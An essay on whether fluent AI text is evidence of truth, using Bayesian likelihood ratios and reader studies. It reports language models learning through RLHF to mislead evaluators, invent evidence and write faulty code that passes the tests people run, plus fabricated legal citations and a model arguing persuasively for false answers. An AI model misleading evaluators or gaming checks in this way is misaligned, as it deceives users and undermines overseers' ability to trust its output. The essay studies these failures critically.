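| A person | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 86% |
| A language model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 71% |

For the person, the odds that the argument is valid become 7/3 × 0.80/0.30, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. The model writes better than the person whether or not its argument is valid, so its good writing is only weak evidence that the argument is valid.

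Fluency is decent evidence of understanding in most human writers because it is hard to write clearly about a difficult subject you don't understand. Confused people tend to contradict themselves or become vague at the point where they are lost. There are exceptions, such as skilled salespeople and debaters, whose fluency we learn to discount.

A muddled answer from a model should lower your confidence from 70% to about 54%, based on the figures in the table. But only six or seven answers in a hundred would be muddled, so you would rarely get this warning.

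Readers often don't know who wrote what they are reading. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of US news articles were partly or wholly AI-generated. If 9% of the arguments you read came from models, and those were valid as often as the rest, a fluent argument of unknown origin should raise your confidence to 84%. If half did, it should raise your confidence only to 77%. Unlabelled model text therefore makes good human writing less useful as evidence too.

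This concerns whether the argument on the page is valid, not whether the writer inferred anything. Block's machine, which stores a reply for every conversation, could print a valid argument without performing an inference.

### How training for approval can lower the ratio

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This rewards correct answers when the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but otherwise it rewards whatever seems right, including persuasive mistakes. Valid arguments may already be mostly fluent, so the fluency of invalid ones has more room to rise. From the person's figures to the model's, P(fluent | valid) rises by less than a fifth, while P(fluent | invalid) triples.

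The ratio can also fall below one. An invented case can fit a hard legal question perfectly even when the honest answer is that no earlier case quite fits. If 85% of valid arguments and 95% of invalid ones sounded confident, a confident tone should lower your belief that an argument is valid from 70% to about 68%.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that chatbots came to make things up so smoothly because raters mark down responses that express doubt or decline to answer, so training favours confident ones. DeVilling also claims that truth plays no part in what the training rewards. That can't be right in general, because raters often notice false answers, and developers train models on problems where a program checks the result. But the argument is plausible for questions on which raters are easy to fool.

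In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with small models that are now long out of date. They gave 35 people a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Some of the arguments came from a model before RLHF and some from the same model afterwards. The researchers used two versions of the training, one with a reward that imitated people's judgements on this task and one with a reward that imitated their general preferences between chatbot answers.

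Training the models raised readers' approval of their answers by 6 percentage points with the task-specific reward and 9 with the general one, although the answers were hardly more often correct. Readers accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after the task-specific training, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% after the general training, up from 46.7%. The trained models learned to select misleading evidence from the passage or invent it. In a programming task that rewarded passing the two simplest tests, the model learned to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people thought of running, and people's acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points.

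These results limit how much evidence a reader's acceptance gives that an answer is right. If readers accept 41% of wrong answers, their acceptance rate for right answers can be at most 2.4 times as high, even if they accept them all. At 65%, the limit is 1.5 times. With the task-specific reward, readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The readers were short of time and the models were tiny by present standards, so these percentages don't carry over to current chatbots.

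### Longer answers, reasoning traces and conversations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. Most didn't know enough to answer the questions themselves. In one part of the study, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some responses consisted only of a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

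Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single-sentence ones, where 0.5 is chance. That difference is too small to be meaningful. In the terms used above, length raised people's confidence even though its likelihood ratio was close to one. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, so the study is a more reliable guide to how people read explanations than to present models.

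A study from 2026 allows a direct calculation of the ratio. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different kinds of explanation. The last two columns follow from the acceptance rates and a starting confidence of 70%:

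| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 72% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 75% |
| A summary of the model's chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 75% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 76% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 77% |

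All of these ratios are low, so a reader who couldn't solve the problems learned little from finding an answer convincing.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted many more right answers with the full chain of thought than with the answer alone, and about the same share of wrong ones. A one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right answers by more. Arguments on both sides gave the best results. These findings are more favorable to chains of thought and one-sided arguments than the paper's conclusion, which is that both persuade people without informing them. With about a hundred right and a hundred wrong answers in each group, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

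In 83% of cases, people found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI, R1, had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument afterwards, without access to the process that produced R1's answer.

In conversation, people may not be able to tell whether an AI's answer is true. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. On the last question, which the student had been unsure of, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 82% of the time when it argued for a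 false one, a difference that could be due to chance. Students were right about this question 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

The study's setup was unusual, because the model was trying to persuade and the researchers had picked questions that people get wrong about half the time. In ordinary conversation, a chatbot mostly argues for what its training has made it likely to treat as true. But the study does show that a capable model's arguments for something false can sound as good as its arguments for something true.

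### When fluency does track truth

In a 2010 paper, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach defended a kind of trust in processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. People take in a statement more easily when they have met it before, and are then more inclined to think it true. Reber and Unkelbach used Bayes' theorem, the source of the rule above, to show that this ease is a reliable sign of truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. If you have read a thousand statements about geography and 900 of them were true, then one that seems familiar is probably true too. Because they worked with Goldman's reliabilism, they concluded that relying on fluency can be justified.

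Ease of reading depends partly on the reader, whereas the fluency in the calculation above is a property of the text. Still, their argument carries over in part, because familiar form is a good sign of truth only where it has occurred together with true content. A model's answer that platypuses are mammals reads easily because many people have written the same thing, and nearly all of them were right. An invented court decision reads easily because it has the form of a real one, though nobody has mentioned it before.

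A reader can also form mostly true beliefs from a source whose fluency is no guide to whether it is right. If a model answers 98% of questions on some subject correctly, a reader who believes every answer will be right 98% of the time, even if the wrong answers are just as polished. The model's accuracy then supports the reader's belief, and it is the starting confidence in the calculation. The experiments deliberately excluded this support. In the study by Palod and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, because with a nearly perfect model anyone who accepts everything looks like a good judge.

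A detailed argument also gives the reader more places to check. Suppose an invalid argument has ten steps, one of which is wrong, and you check five at random, carefully enough to spot any mistake. You have a 50% chance of finding the wrong step. If you find no mistake, the ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, and your confidence that the argument is valid should rise from 70% to 82%. That increase is nearly as large as the one from a person's fluency, and it doesn't depend on how well the model writes.

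Citations are even easier to check. The volume and page number that ChatGPT gave for the Varghese case belong to a different decision, which anyone could have found out in a minute. An answer that mentioned only "several rulings" would have been harder to refute. Looking up a case shows whether it exists, but someone has to read it to tell whether it supports the argument, and to catch the arguments Hicks warns AI can also produce, which subtly hurt the client.

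### Being told something and reading an instrument

Most readers don't check most of what they read, whoever wrote it. Testimony is one thing that can entitle them to believe it anyway. On some accounts, such as Richard Moran's (2005), telling someone something is more than providing evidence. When a doctor tells you that a lump is harmless, she takes responsibility for that being true, and you can complain to her if it isn't. If you only overheard her muttering it, you would have evidence about what she thinks, but she wouldn't have given you her word.

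You can rely on an instrument such as a thermometer only if instruments of that make have been accurate in similar conditions. The instrument doesn't have to believe or mean anything. It also doesn't vouch for its reading, so if the reading is wrong, you can blame only the manufacturer or yourself.

If a chatbot can't take responsibility for a claim, on Moran's account its answers are not testimony and the reader has to treat the chatbot as an instrument. On a Humean view of testimony, the difference between chatbots and people is smaller, because we also need a track record to believe what people say.

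Readers seldom know an assistant's track record. Jones and colleagues varied how accurate the model was in the first four conversations. When the researchers told people the right answer after each conversation, people sided 67% of the time with an assistant that had always been right and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record did not make people more likely to side with the assistant. Outside the laboratory, people mostly ask about things they don't know, and they may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was right.

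Someone other than the reader could keep a record of a tool's accuracy. A developer can measure how often a legal research tool invents things, and a reader who knows that it does so in a quarter of its answers has a much better guide to their reliability than the prose. But the record has to cover the kind of question the reader is asking, because a tool might be nearly perfect on well-known Supreme Court decisions and poor on the rulings of a county court. The record may also go out of date if the company replaces the model.

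A model assigns its own answer a probability that the reader doesn't see. Steyvers and colleagues found that this probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the model's ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers calculated that people's ratings would have been closer to the truth if the explanations had said "I am not sure" when the probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high. So the ordinary explanations left out information that a reader could have used, and readers do respond sensibly to expressions of doubt when they get them.

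### Who answers for the claim?

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains answering for a claim by describing conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep score of one another's commitments. If I assert that the shop is shut, I commit myself to what follows from that, such as that you can't buy milk there now. I also have to give reasons if you challenge me. In return, you may repeat my claim and refer anyone who challenges you to me. If I can't defend the claim, or find that it conflicts with something else I am committed to, I have to withdraw something.

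Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot reliably detects red things, but it makes no claim, because it doesn't understand that being red implies being coloured or rules out being green.

A language model is far better at this game than a parrot. It can list what follows from a claim and what conflicts with it, and give reasons when asked. It can also retract a claim it can't back up, as Brandom's rules require. DeVilling describes a model that stated the exact time in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the time, it apologised and said that it should not have given one.

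However, a model that retracts on demand isn't necessarily keeping track of its commitments, since a speaker who withdraws every claim as soon as anybody objects was never committed to any of them. Readers can test this by challenging a model on claims it can support and claims it can't, with both good and bad objections. If it retracts the time in Tokyo but keeps the sum of 36 and 59, its retractions depend on the reasons, whereas if it retracts both, they depend on the user's tone. ChatGPT failed in the opposite way when it defended the Varghese case, standing by a claim it had no way to support.

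Someone could object that Brandom requires more than good replies, because a person's commitments last. If a colleague told you last week that a case was real, you can go back to her today, and her reputation suffers if it wasn't. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of what it told you unless the software supplies one, and it has no reputation of its own to lose. But Brandom thinks of commitments as something other players attribute, not as a private state of mind. If enough people hold a model to what it has written, and it defends or withdraws those claims for good reasons, it isn't obvious what is missing while the conversation lasts.

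In practice, people and companies are held responsible for what AI systems say. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, responsibility likewise fell on the lawyers. A judge who reads a brief can normally assume that the cases in it exist, because a lawyer has signed it and can lose money or a career if they don't. UNC Law Library mentions a court rule requiring filings to include verification that the legal authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule gives the judge someone to hold responsible for the citations and gives that person a reason to check them, though it doesn't make any model more reliable.

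### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Scientists faced a similar problem with computer simulations, which can involve more steps than anyone could check. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process from start to finish. They name several signs of reliability. Programmers can verify that the code does what its mathematical description requires, and compare its results with measurements. Researchers can check that the results don't depend on some arbitrary assumption. Similar programs may have a history of success or failure, and experts can apply what they know about the subject and the method.

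These indicators fit some AI systems better than others. A proof checker can be verified against an exact specification. A weather model lacks that certainty, but its forecasts can be compared with the weather that follows. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject can't be verified, because nobody can specify the right output in advance. Readers can still compare its answers with known ones, test whether irrelevant changes affect the output, and consult the system's history and the judgement of experts. They can do this for one subject at a time, and a careful reader would have to do it that way.

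A simple reliabilist doesn't require the reader to know any of this, as long as the tool is reliable. On Goldman's amended version, the lawyers weren't justified in believing the Varghese case was real, however good ChatGPT might have been on average, because they could easily have looked it up and would then have dropped the belief. The amendment doesn't count against a lawyer who cites a real case from a reliable tool without looking it up, since the search would have confirmed the belief. Most people would call this lawyer as careless as the others, and an internalist can explain why, since none of them had a good reason to trust the citation.

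### Testing a single recommendation

A reader usually wants to know whether to believe a particular answer, and a track record only covers many answers together. Some questions, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, also have no answer key from which to build a track record. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) offer a measure for single recommendations on such questions. They borrow the word "warrant" from Plantinga but apply it to recommendations instead of beliefs. On their measure, a recommendation has more warrant if it remains supported in a wider range of circumstances.

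Nobody can observe this support directly, so they test whether the model's choice changes. They put the same question to it ten more times, then reword it, for example by swapping the options or asking which is worse. Then they ask about eight narrower cases and eight broader or related ones. The results place the recommendation in one of four categories:

| Category | What happens in the tests |
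|---|---|
| No Warrant | The choice changes when the question is only repeated or reworded |
| Conditional Warrant | It survives that, but changes in a narrower case, such as engineering students |
| Basic Warrant | It survives the narrower cases, but changes in a broader or related one, such as high-school students |
| Strong Warrant | It never changes |

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got No Warrant for 25 of its recommendations and Strong Warrant for 36. The small Llama 3.1 8B got No Warrant for 81. The categories often didn't match the confidence the models stated. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether an artist does better to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for one with 1,000, but they changed their choice when the question was repeated or reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident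 about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its choice stayed the same in every test.

The first tests are strict. One changed choice is enough for a result of No Warrant, and a model that picks the same option 95% of the time has a 40% chance of changing its choice at least once in ten repeats. Vardi and Sedoc accept this strictness because wavering between two options can be a sign that neither is much better.

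Experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions designed to fall into the four categories, as a test of whether the categories mean anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the intended category 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano's 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. People also agreed more about questions on which the models' recommendations had more warrant, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the models and a weaker one for the seventh. Agreement is an unreliable standard, though, since only about 64% of people gave the same answer about whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

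Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge a more basic limit of the measure, which is that a model whose answers never changed would receive Strong Warrant for all of them. They present the idea as a relative of the safety condition, but safety requires a belief to stay true in nearby situations, and these tests show only that the answer stays the same. A pass therefore means little unless the reader already has some reason to think the model is reliable on the subject. A failure is more informative. If swapping the order of two options reverses the recommendation, the reader learns that it didn't rest on the merits of the options, whatever reasons the model gave.

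### The feeling of knowing

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think fluent answers change what readers do as well as what they believe. A search engine returns a list of documents and leaves people to compare them and decide which to trust. A chatbot returns one finished answer that doesn't show any disagreement between the sources. Readers then rely on plausible wording instead of evaluating the answer, and get "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". They call this condition Epistemia.

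Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their argument partly on a view of language models as random walks through a network of words, in which nothing inside the system separates true continuations from false ones. The evidence is against this view. Researchers have found internal markers of truth in large models that hold up reasonably well across subjects, and even GPT-3.5's probabilities distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than its readers could. But the paper's claim about readers doesn't depend on this view, because a model could distinguish truth from falsehood very well internally and still produce prose from which nobody could tell what is true.

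It is sometimes reasonable to rely on other people's judgement. Someone who looks up a spelling in a dictionary doesn't need to weigh the evidence for it, because editors have done that work and are responsible for the result. But when an AI system writes a new answer, perhaps nobody has weighed the evidence.

The experiments on readers support only part of the claim. They show that people judge answers badly, not that they fail to judge them. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer rejected two in five of the correct ones, so they weren't accepting whatever they read. These studies were designed to test what people can tell from the text, so they used questions that people couldn't easily check, and Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult other sources. To find out whether fluent answers make people stop checking, researchers would have to let participants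 check, then compare how often they opened a source when given a finished answer and when given a list of links.
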